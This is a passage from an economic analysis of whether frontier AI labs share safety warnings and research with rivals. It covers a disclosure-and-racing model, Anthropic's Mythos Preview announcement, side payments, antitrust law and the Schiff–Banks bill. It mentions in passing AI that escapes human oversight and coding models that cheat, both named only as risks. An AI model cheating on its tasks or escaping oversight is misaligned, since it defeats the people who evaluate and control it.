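If the rival speeds up its research in response, the lab loses K₁ if the lab is advanced and K₀ if it is not. K₁ is larger because an advanced lab has a lead to lose. Compared with staying silent, a warning is worth b − m if the rival keeps its planned pace and b − m − K if it speeds up, where K is whichever of the two losses applies.

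Let x be the probability that the rival speeds up after a warning. A lab with evidence of a hazard then warns whenever m is below b − Kx, so the probabilities of a warning are

z₁ = (b − K₁x)/C for an advanced lab

z₀ = (b − K₀x)/C for any other lab

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Whenever x is above zero, z₁ is smaller than z₀.

The rival gains v₁ by speeding up against an advanced lab and a smaller amount, v₀, against any other. Speeding up costs it c, plus a further h once a warning has confirmed that the technology is dangerous. After a warning, speeding up therefore pays only if the probability that the lab is advanced is at least

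u = (c + h − v₀)/(v₁ − v₀)

Ding assumes that a rival that hears no news keeps its planned pace.

### How often the rival speeds up

Let q be the probability that a lab with evidence of a hazard is advanced. Ding's Theorem 1 describes the only equilibrium in which labs issue warnings:

- If q is at or below u, the rival never speeds up.
- If q is above u, the rival speeds up after a warning with probability x = b/B, or with certainty if b is at least B, where

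B = K₁ + (1 − q)u(K₁ − K₀)/(q − u)

In Ding's numerical example, q = 0.7, v₁ = 10, v₀ = 0, c = h = 3, K₁ = 3, K₀ = 1 and C = 12, which gives u = 0.6 and B = 6.6. If b = 4, the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. The table compares this with the outcomes if labs expected the rival never to react or always to react.

| Labs expect the rival to speed up | Advanced labs that warn | Other labs that warn | Probability that a lab that warns is advanced | Rival's gain from speeding up |
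|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 33% | 33% | 70% | +1.0 |
| After 61% of warnings | 18% | 28% | 60% | 0 |
| Always | 8% | 25% | 44% | −1.6 |

If the rival never reacted to warnings, enough advanced labs would issue them to make reacting worthwhile. If it always reacted, most advanced labs would keep quiet, and the rival would usually be racing a lab with no lead worth chasing. The rival has no reason to change its behavior only if it reacts 61% of the time.

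Labs report 21% of the hazards they could prove, but would report 33% if the rival never reacted to warnings. When a warning costs 3 to prepare, an advanced lab withholds it even though another lab with the same evidence would issue it.

If b is no larger than K₀, there is also an equilibrium in which no lab warns, because the rival would take any warning as proof of a lead and speed up. Ding considers this outcome less plausible. Labs without a lead have the least to fear from giving a warning, so a rival that understood this would not take a warning as a sign of a lead.

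### The same reluctance without any help to the rival

In the alliance model of Heydari and colleagues, a strong firm refuses to ally with a weak one because sharing its research would lower a competitor's costs. In Ding's model, the rival has to do all the research itself, and the advanced lab withholds its findings only because news of them might prompt the rival to work faster. A lab could therefore remove every technical detail from a safety report and still have a commercial reason not to release it.

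Drug companies provide some evidence that competition discourages voluntary disclosure. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* finds that the approval of a competitor's drug makes a firm 13% less likely to report its clinical trial results. But trial results also show how good a drug is, so firms may be withholding them to hide weak products rather than to protect a competitive advantage.

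In one of the two models, a weak firm always wants a link with a strong one. In the other, a rival may be better off if the lab says nothing about its progress, because the rival then avoids a costly race. In Ding's example, the rival gains nothing on average from speeding up after a warning.

### What happens as the gap widens

Ding's main result applies only if the rival can still catch up. If it can't, v₁ is lower than v₀, so news of the lead discourages the rival, and an advanced lab may want to advertise its progress. Ding mentions this reversal only in a footnote, but it matters a great deal for developers of very unequal strength.

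A wider gap can be represented by a lower v₁, since the rival is less likely to win the race. With the other values unchanged, the model gives:

| Rival's gain from racing an advanced lab (v₁) | Rival speeds up after a warning | Advanced labs that warn | Other labs that warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 89% | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 61% | 18% | 28% |
| 9 | 27% | 27% | 31% |
| 8.5 or less | Never | 33% | 33% |

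Advanced labs withhold the most when a rival is close enough to catch up. They become less reluctant to share as the gap widens, and stop being reluctant well before the gap is large enough for a disclosure to discourage the rival. In the alliance model, by contrast, a wider gap makes the strong firm less willing to share.

A wider gap also gives the advanced lab more to lose, but this has little effect on how often it warns. If K₁ doubles from 3 to 6, the rival expects advanced labs to be more secretive, so it speeds up after only 27% of warnings. Advanced labs then warn 20% of the time, up from 18%.

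A wide gap makes the lab eager to disclose only if the rival had also been planning to speed up. Ding assumes that it had not, so discouraging news would not change its pace. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) studies a race where discouragement does matter. Two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent, and each chooses how hard to work. If they can see each other's progress and don't discount the future, the equations imply that a firm with no breakthrough cuts its effort by 30% when its rival makes one. A firm that already has one breakthrough raises its effort by 76% when its rival makes its first, because the two are now level.

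Kocourek finds that when progress is private, a firm reveals a breakthrough at once only if research is hard. Its rival is then likely to be stuck for a long time, so the news mostly discourages the rival. If research is easy, the rival will soon catch up, so the firm stays silent.

Evidence from drug development fits this pattern. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (Zhang, 2024) finds that firms invest less in a disease area after a strong rival discloses that it has started early trials there, and more after a weak rival does. A competitor's lead probably discourages an AI lab less, because a lab that finishes second can still sell its model, while a drug patent can keep competitors out for years.

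### When voluntary warnings lower accident risk

A warning helps defenders lower the shared risk of an accident by σ, but a rival that speeds up in response raises it by τ. The average effect is therefore τx − σ, which is negative if the protection outweighs the extra racing.

Ding proves that voluntary warnings lower the risk overall if the lab's only reward is a lower chance of an accident. Let L be the lab's loss from an accident and J its market loss if the rival speeds up. The lab then warns only if

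L(σ − τx) ≥ m + Jx

The right-hand side is the lab's preparation costs plus the business it loses. Since this total is positive, σ must be larger than τx, so the lab would not pay for a warning that made an accident more likely.

The proof fails if the lab gets something else from warning, such as publicity, legal protection or a payment. It can also fail if the lab counts harm to its own users but ignores the people a faster rival would endanger.

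A government might still want to reward warnings, because a lab ignores the losses an accident would cause to others. In Ding's example, σ is 3 percentage points, τ is 4 points and L is 25. The overall accident probability is 3.6% if no lab can warn.

| Outside reward for a warning | Rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | −0.020 |
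| 1.7 | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 (b = 4, as above) | 61% | −0.024 |
| 4.2 | 75% | 0 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

A modest reward nearly doubles the benefit, but a large one makes accidents more likely. Even the best reward lowers the accident probability by only about 0.04 percentage points. If every lab with evidence gave a warning and no rival reacted, the probability would fall by 0.6 points, fifteen times as much.

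Rewards help only if the lab's own loss from an accident (L) is fairly small. In this example, once L reaches 140, any reward increases the risk, because the lab already has enough reason to warn. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, by Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, also finds that a moderate subsidy for disclosure works best, in a different model where firms race to invest first in a risky project.

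A regulator who looked only at the number and quality of warnings would miss that a large reward makes the race faster. Up to b = B, the share of warnings that come from advanced labs stays at exactly 60%. A larger reward makes more of the advanced labs want to warn, but the rival also reacts more often, which keeps some of them silent.

### Confidential warnings

A lab can also warn defenders without telling its rival. Ding adds a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders, so a confidential report lowers the accident probability by 2 points instead of 3. With the reward of 3.25, one is worth 3.75 to the lab before costs, compared with 4 for a public warning.

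With the confidential channel available, an advanced lab goes public only if its expected loss from the rival's reaction is no more than the difference, 0.25. The lab loses 3 if the rival speeds up, so the rival can speed up after at most 0.25/3, or about 8%, of public warnings, compared with 61% without the channel.

About 31% of advanced labs with evidence now report it, up from 18%, and a third of those reports are confidential. Other labs report publicly, and the share that do so rises from 28% to 33%. The accident probability falls by 0.159 points, more than six times the reduction from public warnings alone.

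This assumes that confidential reports never leak and that defenders can act on them quietly. Confidential reports alone would still do better than public warnings alone if each report prevented at least 15% as much risk as a public warning.

Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a firm's internal progress stays hidden, the more tempted it is to break an agreement with a rival to slow down, because it can build a larger lead before the rival responds. A confidential channel that hides progress from a rival could weaken such an agreement, even as it encourages labs to report hazards.

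### Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview

The clearest recent example is Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* announcement of April 7, 2026. An unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the general public but gave access to launch partners, including Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations so they could find and fix flaws.

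Anthropic issued a public warning but reported the flaws privately to the people responsible for the software, because over 99% were still unpatched, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). For some flaws, the company also published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that can later prove what it knew at the time.

Defenders did benefit, as the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Claude Mythos. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that it surpassed earlier models at cyberattacks but could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own.

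The case differs from the model because competitors did not have to infer Anthropic's progress; Carlini and colleagues published it. In one test, Mythos Preview produced working attacks on the Firefox browser 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model had managed two in several hundred attempts. Competitors could have known even earlier, because on March 26 a leaked draft described the new model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*).

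A rival could close Anthropic's lead. A month after the announcement, a source told Axios that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on par with Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). By Ding's reasoning, Anthropic was therefore the kind of lab most likely to keep quiet. Its disclosure doesn't refute Ding's model, because advanced labs in the model still warn some of the time, and nobody outside the labs can count the warnings they withheld.

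OpenAI executives suggested that Anthropic had other motives. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the presentation "fear-based marketing", as Ding notes. In an internal memo, its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, described Anthropic's story as built on "fear, restriction" and elite control, according to Fortune's *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections* (2026). OpenAI, as a competitor, has its own reasons to say this, but if publicity was part of Anthropic's reward, the proof that voluntary warnings lower accident risk does not apply to this case.

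### Whether OpenAI sped up

In the weeks after the announcement, OpenAI told investors that it had an advantage in computing power, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). On April 14 it opened its cybersecurity program to thousands of individual defenders and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. It released GPT-5.5 on April 23.

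Much of this was under way before the warning. OpenAI launched the security program on February 5, according to its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By late March, it had reportedly finished pretraining GPT-5.5, then codenamed Spud, and decided to close its video app Sora, partly to free computing power for the model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. In Ding's model, moving computing power this way counts as speeding up, but here it came before the warning.

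OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which describes the April 14 expansion, does not mention Anthropic and presents the program as the result of years of work. Even if Anthropic's announcement prompted the expansion, giving defenders better tools is not the same as rushing to build a more dangerous model. Ding makes this distinction and says that the public record cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. To find out, an investigator would need to compare OpenAI's internal plans from before the March leak with what it did afterwards.

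There is better evidence that OpenAI reacts to news of progress in general. Ding cites OpenAI's statement that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. Those rumors did not involve a safety warning.

### Warnings are not safety methods

Ding's model covers evidence of a hazard, but a safety alliance would mostly share methods for making models safe. A method may reveal less about a lab's progress. Google's finding about accidentally graded reasoning came from a small training run that a much weaker lab could have done. In Ding's example, the rival stops reacting once q falls from 0.7 to 0.6, so a lab loses little by disclosing a finding that ordinary labs make nearly as often as advanced ones. A method for controlling behavior that appears only in the strongest unreleased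 models would reveal much more.

Unlike a warning, a method can also make it safer for the rival to speed up. Ding does not study this, but its effect follows from the equations. If the lab includes a method that lowers τ from 4 points to 3, the rival speeds up after 94% of warnings instead of 61%, and the reduction in accident probability shrinks from 0.024 points to 0.006. This calculation leaves out any benefit of the method to a rival that keeps its planned pace, which could easily be larger.

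When a frontier lab publishes a safety finding to help small developers, other frontier labs read it too, and they may be the competitors most likely to react because they are close enough to catch up. Sharing the finding privately with a developer that is far behind avoids most of this problem, provided that developer keeps it to itself.

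## Payment for safety research and the limits set by antitrust law

A developer with little research to offer a frontier lab can still offer a side payment, which is money, equity or other value that one partner gives the other to make a link worthwhile. A fairly small payment can reverse the stronger firm's refusal to form a link, but the model of Heydari and colleagues does not allow side payments.

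### How large the payment has to be

In the four-firm example (θ = 0.3, φ = 3.52), the strong firm loses 9.5 by keeping its link to a weak firm, while the weak firm gains 64.3. If the weak firm pays the strong firm any amount between those two figures, both are better off than if the link were cut. The smallest such payment is about 15% of the weak firm's gain, or 2.3% of its profit.

The general formula is simple when research is very expensive. Let x and y be the cost reductions that the strong and the weak firm supply under full sharing, and q the output of each firm. By the earlier derivation, keeping the link costs the strong firm q(3x − (4n − 2)y)/(n + 1). Swapping the two firms gives the weak firm's gain, q((4n − 2)x − 3y)/(n + 1). The share of its gain that the weak firm must hand over is therefore

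(3x − (4n − 2)y) / ((4n − 2)x − 3y)

This is largest, at 3/(4n − 2), when the weak firm contributes nothing (y = 0). It falls to zero at the productivity threshold, above which the strong firm wants the link anyway.

| Firms in the market | Largest share of the weak firm's gain needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 21% |
| 6 | 14% |
| 10 | 8% |

Cheaper research raises the share somewhat. With four firms and φ = 1, the share is 22% at θ = 0.3 and approaches 29% as θ nears zero.

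Firms outside the link lose profit because, once the two partners share with each other, each partner does about half as much research, and each unit of that research adds half as much to an outsider's output. Each outsider's profit falls by 6q(x + y)/(n + 1), while the partners together gain (4n − 5)q(x + y)/(n + 1). The partners gain more than the single outsider loses when there are three firms, but less than the outsiders lose in total when there are four or more. In the example, the partners together gain 54.8 and the two outsiders lose 66.0.

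### Which networks payments can hold together

In *The Formation of Networks with Transfers among Players*, Bloch and Jackson (2004) let each player name an offer or a demand for every possible link, and a link forms if the offers cover the demands. Under their version of pairwise stability for this case, a network is stable if every linked pair's combined profit is at least as high with the link as without it, and no unlinked pair could raise its combined profit by linking. When research is very expensive, 4n − 5 is always positive, so the complete network is stable however wide the productivity gap.

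The test still applies to only one link at a time. Bloch and Jackson show that payments large enough to protect each link separately may not stop a player from dropping several together. Here, a strong firm gains 9.5 by cutting one weak partner but 30.9 by cutting both. To prevent it from cutting both, each weak firm would have to pay about 15.5, or 24% of what its own link is worth.

Payments fail if the two strong firms act together. The strong firms gain 280 in total by dropping both weak firms, while the weak firms lose 273, so even a payment equal to the weak firms' entire loss would not match the strong firms' gain. A payment of 15% is therefore enough only if the strong firms decide separately.

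Outsiders might also pay to stop a link. In one of Bloch and Jackson's examples, two linked players earn 3 each while two others earn nothing. If the other two also link, all four earn 1 each. The first pair would pay up to 2 each to prevent the second link, and the second pair would need at least 1 each to give it up. In the four-firm alliance, the outsiders would also lose more from the mixed link than the partners would gain.

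In the star networks of Goyal and Joshi, the hub instead pays the outer firms, which would otherwise cut their links to it. With more firms, the star is stable over a wider range of link costs, because a hub with more partners can afford larger subsidies. A frontier lab might similarly pay a small team if the team's method were worth more to the lab than to anyone else because of the lab's larger sales. An ordinary weak developer has to pay the lab because of the productivity gap between them.

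### Why a sale of research might fail

A buyer can't judge a safety method without seeing it, and once it has seen the method it may no longer need to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. It is especially awkward for safety findings because much of their value may lie in a short warning such as "do not grade the model's written reasoning".

Resale is a second problem. Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun (2020), in *Reselling Information*, study a seller whose information is worth 1 to each of two buyers. If neither can resell it, the seller earns 1/2 from each. If they can, the price drops almost to zero once one buyer has the information, because that buyer and the seller then compete to supply the other. Each buyer may therefore wait for the other to buy first. The seller does best by choosing one buyer who must buy first and charging that buyer 1/2.

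The seller can solve the resale problem by collecting the money in advance. It first sells one buyer a token that has no value in itself, then sells the information to the other buyer at a high price. The first buyer is willing to pay for the token because its holder avoids that high price and can get the information almost free afterwards. Ali and colleagues show that the seller then earns about as much as if resale were impossible. A frontier lab could do something similar by charging several developers a subscription before releasing any results.

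Unlike the buyers in this model, AI developers compete with each other, so a small developer that has paid for a method has some reason to keep it from its rivals. Resale may therefore be less of a threat than it is in the model. Publication is a greater threat, because a lab that intends to publish a finding can charge only for early access.

If a frontier lab fears a partner's accidents enough to share its safety research for free, a partner that knows this can refuse to pay. Payment matters most for research that helps the partner's product but does little to protect the lab.

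### Equity stakes and paid access

A small developer without profits could give the frontier lab shares instead of paying with its investors' money. If the lab owned 15% of the weak firm in the four-firm example, its share of that firm's gain of 64.3 would cover its own loss of 9.5. The partners would not have to price each finding, and the lab would benefit whenever its research helped the smaller firm. However, the lab would also have less reason to compete with a firm it partly owned.

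Large AI developers already make deals that combine investment with technology. Amazon, which builds its own models, has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. In both cases, a company that develops AI puts money into a frontier lab, as the alliance model requires. But the deals center on computing power and access to models, and the right to sell a model does not by itself include the research that made it safe. The deals are evidence that rivals can agree on payment, but not that anyone pays for safety research.

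A lab could also charge to run its safety classifier on a smaller developer's outputs, returning warnings without revealing how the classifier works. Companies that build products on a rented frontier model already pay for its safety training as part of the fee, without learning how the training was done. The arrangement is less attractive to a rival developer, which would have to show its model's outputs to a competitor. The lab also risks distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, because a customer that collected enough warnings could use them to train its own classifier.

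### What US antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead explains, courts condemn some agreements automatically, including those to fix prices, limit output or divide a market. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm. Felstead expects most exchanges of safety research to pass this test.

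The alliance model gives a regulator some reason to look closely. In the four-firm example, keeping the mixed link raises the market price from 117.4 to 118.0, because the partners do less research. That is an unintended effect of sharing. Felstead's main concerns are agreements that go beyond research:

- Labs that jointly delay a model may be limiting output.
- Labs that agree not to undercut each other, so that they can afford safety work, are fixing prices.
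- Labs that leave different groups of customers to each other are dividing the market.
- Labs that exchange release dates or pricing plans may find it easier to collude.

Antitrust law makes it harder to base payment on profit. To calculate 15% of the weak firm's gain, the partners need to know how much the research would add to its profit. That depends on the firm's costs and expected sales, which competitors are not supposed to discuss. A fixed fee or an independent valuer would reduce this problem.

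In December 2024, the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, leaving companies with less guidance. The agencies said the guidelines did not reflect later court decisions, according to Hogan Lovells' *The FTC and DOJ seek public comment on antitrust guidance*. The guidelines had included "safety zones" for collaborations the agencies presumed lawful. One covered partners with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another covered research that at least three other independent efforts could replace.

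Felstead doubts that either zone would have helped frontier labs. The first would have favored alliances between small developers. Two firms with 3% and 5% of the market would have qualified, but a lab with 25% would not have, whoever its partner was.

The agencies began work on a replacement on February 23, 2026 (Berger 2026, *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input for Guidance on Business Collaborations*). They had issued no guidance on AI security by August, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

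The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to it, and partners that notify the agencies can limit any damages to the actual harm instead of three times that amount. But the act requires a contract and excludes agreements that restrict sales. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses in development for safety reasons. Another suggestion is for the agencies to write new guidelines with a safe harbor, a set of conditions under which safety collaboration would be presumed lawful.

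Labs can also ask the DOJ for a business review letter, which states whether the DOJ intends to sue over a proposed agreement. The letter does not bind the DOJ later, and the DOJ may decline to issue one. Just Security adds that such reviews often take months, which is too slow for an urgent security problem.

### The Schiff–Banks bill

Felstead favors an exemption modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) proposes such an exemption for AI. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, and two representatives introduced a House version the same day. The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust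 laws* (2026). The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists introduction as the only action.

The bill would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could provide or exchange information and assistance about serious AI security risks, and they could agree to delay or limit a model if they first notified the DOJ. The risks include theft or distillation by China and other named countries, help with weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human oversight. Because the bill covers providing information as well as exchanging it, a frontier lab could share information with a developer that has nothing to offer in return.

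To meet the conditions, the companies must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, meaning that at most an insubstantial part of the action may serve any other purpose. In court, they would have to prove this themselves. A recipient must use what it receives only for security and have internal controls that limit other uses. Even then, a court could stop the collaboration if the DOJ showed that it was likely to increase the risks overall.

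A test for dangerous biological knowledge would fit these conditions well. A method that stops a coding model from cheating would fit less well because it also improves the product. The bill has no provision on payment, and a court might decide that a lab selling its research also has a commercial purpose. The exemption would therefore be safest for research that labs give away, and least certain for the commercially useful research that a frontier lab has most reason to charge for.

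### The dispute over an exemption

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 17, 2026) collects answers from antitrust experts on whether AI companies need special protection to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Slowing or coordinating releases is a harder case than sharing research, because it limits what customers can buy. Most of the experts rejected an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful.

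One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought Congress might write rules that technology soon made obsolete, whereas agencies could amend their guidance more easily. A third preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives. A fourth, by contrast, wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, to keep competition from gradually weakening.

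The article in Just Security argues for legislation. Its authors helped develop the proposal behind the bill, so they are not neutral. They argue that guidance cannot stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. The agencies issued a reassuring statement on cybersecurity in April 2014, but companies remained uncertain enough that Congress passed the information-sharing act 20 months later.

Both sides see the same weakness in existing law, which is that a court applying the rule of reason looks at competition and may give little weight to public safety. One of the Chamber's experts cited a Supreme Court case, *National Society of Professional Engineers*, as a possible bar to weighing competition against other benefits, and warned that accepting safety as a justification would invite many others. The Just Security article concludes, for the same reason, that only Congress can protect an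 agreement to delay a dangerous model. Its argument is strong for joint delays but weaker for ordinary safety findings, which existing law probably already allows companies to share.

An exemption might not last, either. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in February 2026 Congress renewed the 2015 cybersecurity act only until the end of September.

### Whether large and small developers would benefit equally

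The bill makes no distinction by size. Just Security argues that small startups need it more, because they can spend less on legal advice and have fewer ways to collaborate on security. The alliance model partly supports this. Suppose legal risk costs each partner the same amount for every link. Starting from full sharing in the four-firm example, the links survive up to these costs:

| Link | Highest legal cost per partner |
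|---|---|
| Between the two strong firms | 49 |
| Between a strong and a weak firm, with a side payment | 27 |
| Between the two weak firms | 4.6 |
| Between a strong and a weak firm, without a payment | None, since the strong firm already wants to cut it |

Legal risk ends links between weak firms first because those firms have so little research to exchange. A safe harbor could restore these links. It would restore links between strong and weak firms only if the partners could also agree on a payment, and the bill leaves the legality of payments unclear. Without payments or a fear of shared accidents, a frontier lab freed from legal risk would share with its equals but still refuse weaker developers.

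The bill's conditions are also harder for small firms to meet. A large lab can keep its security team separate from its product teams, but at a startup the same engineer may work on both, which makes it hard to show that a rival's method was used only for security. Chinese developers are unlikely to benefit at all, because their acquisition of American AI is one of the risks the bill is meant to prevent.

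Some smaller developers suspect that the larger ones want coordination for their own advantage. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked in September 2026 for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, replied that such calls looked like a disguised anticompetitive scheme to let dominant labs define the industry's safety standards. Critics have made a similar complaint about a standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are reportedly planning.

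The bill only partly addresses this objection. It would not protect boycotts or attempts to monopolize a market, but it would not require labs that share with each other to admit anyone else. A government that wanted smaller developers to benefit could make the exemption conditional on offering the same safety findings to any developer able to protect them. This condition would reduce the labs' incentive to share at all, since each finding would reach more competitors.

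## Alliances between unequal firms in other industries

A change in the law would do little for weak developers if strong ones refused to work with them anyway. Other industries have formed thousands of research alliances, so economists can check whether firms choose partners like themselves. Their studies mostly compare firms by size or number of partners, because outsiders can rarely see how much research a firm gets for its money.

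### Whether a size gap makes joint research less likely

The most direct test is *Why Firms Form (or do not Form) RJVS* (Röller, Siebert and Tombak, 2007), which uses filings that firms make under the National Cooperative Research Act to limit their antitrust damages. It concludes that differences in size discourage firms from forming research joint ventures, and that the chance to share costs encourages them to.

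Röller, Siebert and Tombak (2000) describe the method in an earlier working paper, *Strategic Choice of Partners*. They matched 445 firms from 174 American joint ventures registered between 1988 and 1994 into 20,942 pairs, of which only 502 (2.4%) had a venture in common. For each pair, they measured the difference in assets as a share of the larger firm's assets, then adjusted it for the number of firms in the venture. A larger gap made a joint venture less likely (estimate −0.114, standard error 0.033).

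A venture is clearly less likely when the firms differ more in size, but it is hard to say how much less likely it becomes when one firm is, for example, twice as large as the other, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. By the paper's own definition, the adjusted gap cannot exceed 1.44, yet the paper reports an average of 1.24 and a maximum of 1.67.

The test also differs from the alliance model in two ways. It measures the gap between firms in assets rather than productivity, and a small firm can be very good at research. Also, only about 19% of the pairs were in the same broad industry, and an aerospace company that turns down a small ceramics maker isn't protecting its sales from a competitor. Firms of similar size may instead form alliances because they find it easier to split costs.

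Röller and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of two rivals that start with different production costs. If they do research separately, the larger, lower-cost firm does more of it and the cost gap widens. A joint venture lowers both firms' costs equally, so the gap stays the same. The smaller firm would be willing to pay more than half of the research costs for this. But once the gap is wide enough, the larger firm loses more from the venture than the smaller one gains, and no division of the costs satisfies both. A side payment can therefore fail even without several strong firms acting together.

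The evidence is mixed on whether sharing makes firms do less research, which is central to the model of Heydari and colleagues. In the working paper, firms on average spent a larger share of their revenue on research after forming a venture. But Röller and colleagues also cite a 1996 study by Irwin and Klenow, which found that members of Sematech, a research consortium of American chip makers, cut their research spending relative to the rest of the industry. Those firms were closer to being direct rivals, as in the model, although they may also have saved money by no longer repeating each other's work.

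### What firms gain from partners and lose to rivals

König, Liu and Zenou estimate the benefit of partners' research separately from the harm from competitors. They followed 1,186 American firms and 1,010 collaborations from 1967 to 2006. In their main estimate, 100 extra units of output by a research partner raise a firm's output by 1.06 units, and 100 extra units by a competitor in the same industry lower it by 1.89 units.

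Many partners are also competitors. Two firms in the same market had 2.3 times the odds of forming an alliance as two firms in different markets. When a partner in the same market grows by 100 units, the combined effect of the alliance and the competition is a loss of 0.83 units for the firm. This result is fragile. When König and colleagues corrected for the possibility that firms choose partners for reasons that also affect their output, the estimated benefit from a partner rose from 1.06 to about 5.8 units, enough to outweigh the effect of competition. That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 3.4.

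They did not test whether unequal firms avoid each other, but their equation can be used to estimate how a size gap affects each partner's output. If two competitors producing 100 and 5 units form an alliance, the main estimates imply that, leaving other firms aside, the smaller firm's output rises by about 1.06 units and the larger firm's by only 0.04. The larger firm would lose from the alliance only if its partner were less than about 0.8% of its size.

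The weaker firm gains far more, as in the model of Heydari and colleagues, but the stronger firm usually gains a little too. It might still refuse because a gain of 0.04 units of output would be worth less than the staff time. These figures are averages over many industries, and competition could do more harm in a market where a few AI labs sell similar products.

Technological similarity also affects which firms form alliances. On one of the two measures König and colleagues use, alliances become more likely as two firms' patents become more alike, up to about a third of the maximum similarity, and less likely after that. Firms seem to want partners that know enough to understand their work but don't duplicate it. This pattern is closer to Zirulia's model of specialities than to a simple ranking by productivity.

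### Hubs with many smaller partners

*The rise and fall of R&D networks* (Tomasello, Napoletano and colleagues, 2017) maps 8,835 publicly announced alliances among 9,499 firms. In its networks for 1986 to 2009, a few hubs have very many partners and the firms around them have only a few. In a nested network, poorly connected firms share their partners with better connected ones. On a scale from 0 (random) to 1 (fully nested), the whole network scored 0.999 in its busiest years, 1994 to 1997.

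Firms also tended somewhat to ally with firms that had a similar number of alliances. The correlation between partners' numbers of alliances was positive in every period but never above 0.27, where 1 would mean perfect matching. Part of this correlation may come from the method, because Tomasello and colleagues count a project with several members as a link between every pair, which automatically gives those members similar numbers of partners.

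They also estimated how likely pairs of firms were to form new alliances. When both firms were already in the network, doubling the ratio between their numbers of partners made an alliance about 8% less likely in 1986–1997 and 25% less likely in 1998–2009. But newcomers preferred well-connected firms. In 1986–1997, an established firm with twice as many partners as another was about 69% more likely to form an alliance with a given newcomer.

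Real alliance networks therefore look more like hubs with many smaller partners than like separate clusters of strong and weak firms. This is evidence against the clustered network as a general description of industry, but it isn't decisive, because a firm with few partners may be excellent at research. The pharmaceutical sector formed more of these alliances than any other, and a small biotechnology company with a promising drug has a rare speciality rather than a low θ.

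Some of the matching by size may also occur without firms refusing weak partners. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Determinants of Research Joint Venture Formation*, a study of European joint ventures by Marín, Siotis and Hernán, finds that larger firms and firms with more experience of joint research take part more often. If most participants are large firms, they will often end up in ventures with each other.

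None of these studies shows a strong firm dropping a weak partner. Firms announce new alliances but seldom announce when they end, so Tomasello and colleagues had to assume that each lasted three years. Because the evidence covers only which links form, it does not test the alliance model's main result, which is about which links break.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

Safety programs are a closer comparison for AI safety research, because the accidents they address also harm firms that did nothing wrong. After the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a presidential panel recommended a new industry body, according to Claims Journal (2010). Nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. One of its leaders told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, that the industry had needed "a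 mechanism to help each other focus on safety".

According to an NRC document, every organization that operates or builds commercial nuclear plants in the United States has belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) from the start. Strong operators therefore did not leave weak ones out. INPO told the Senate that it evaluates each plant, sends teams to help, and reviews how well plants find and correct their own problems. It also runs a worldwide exchange of operating information among utilities, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

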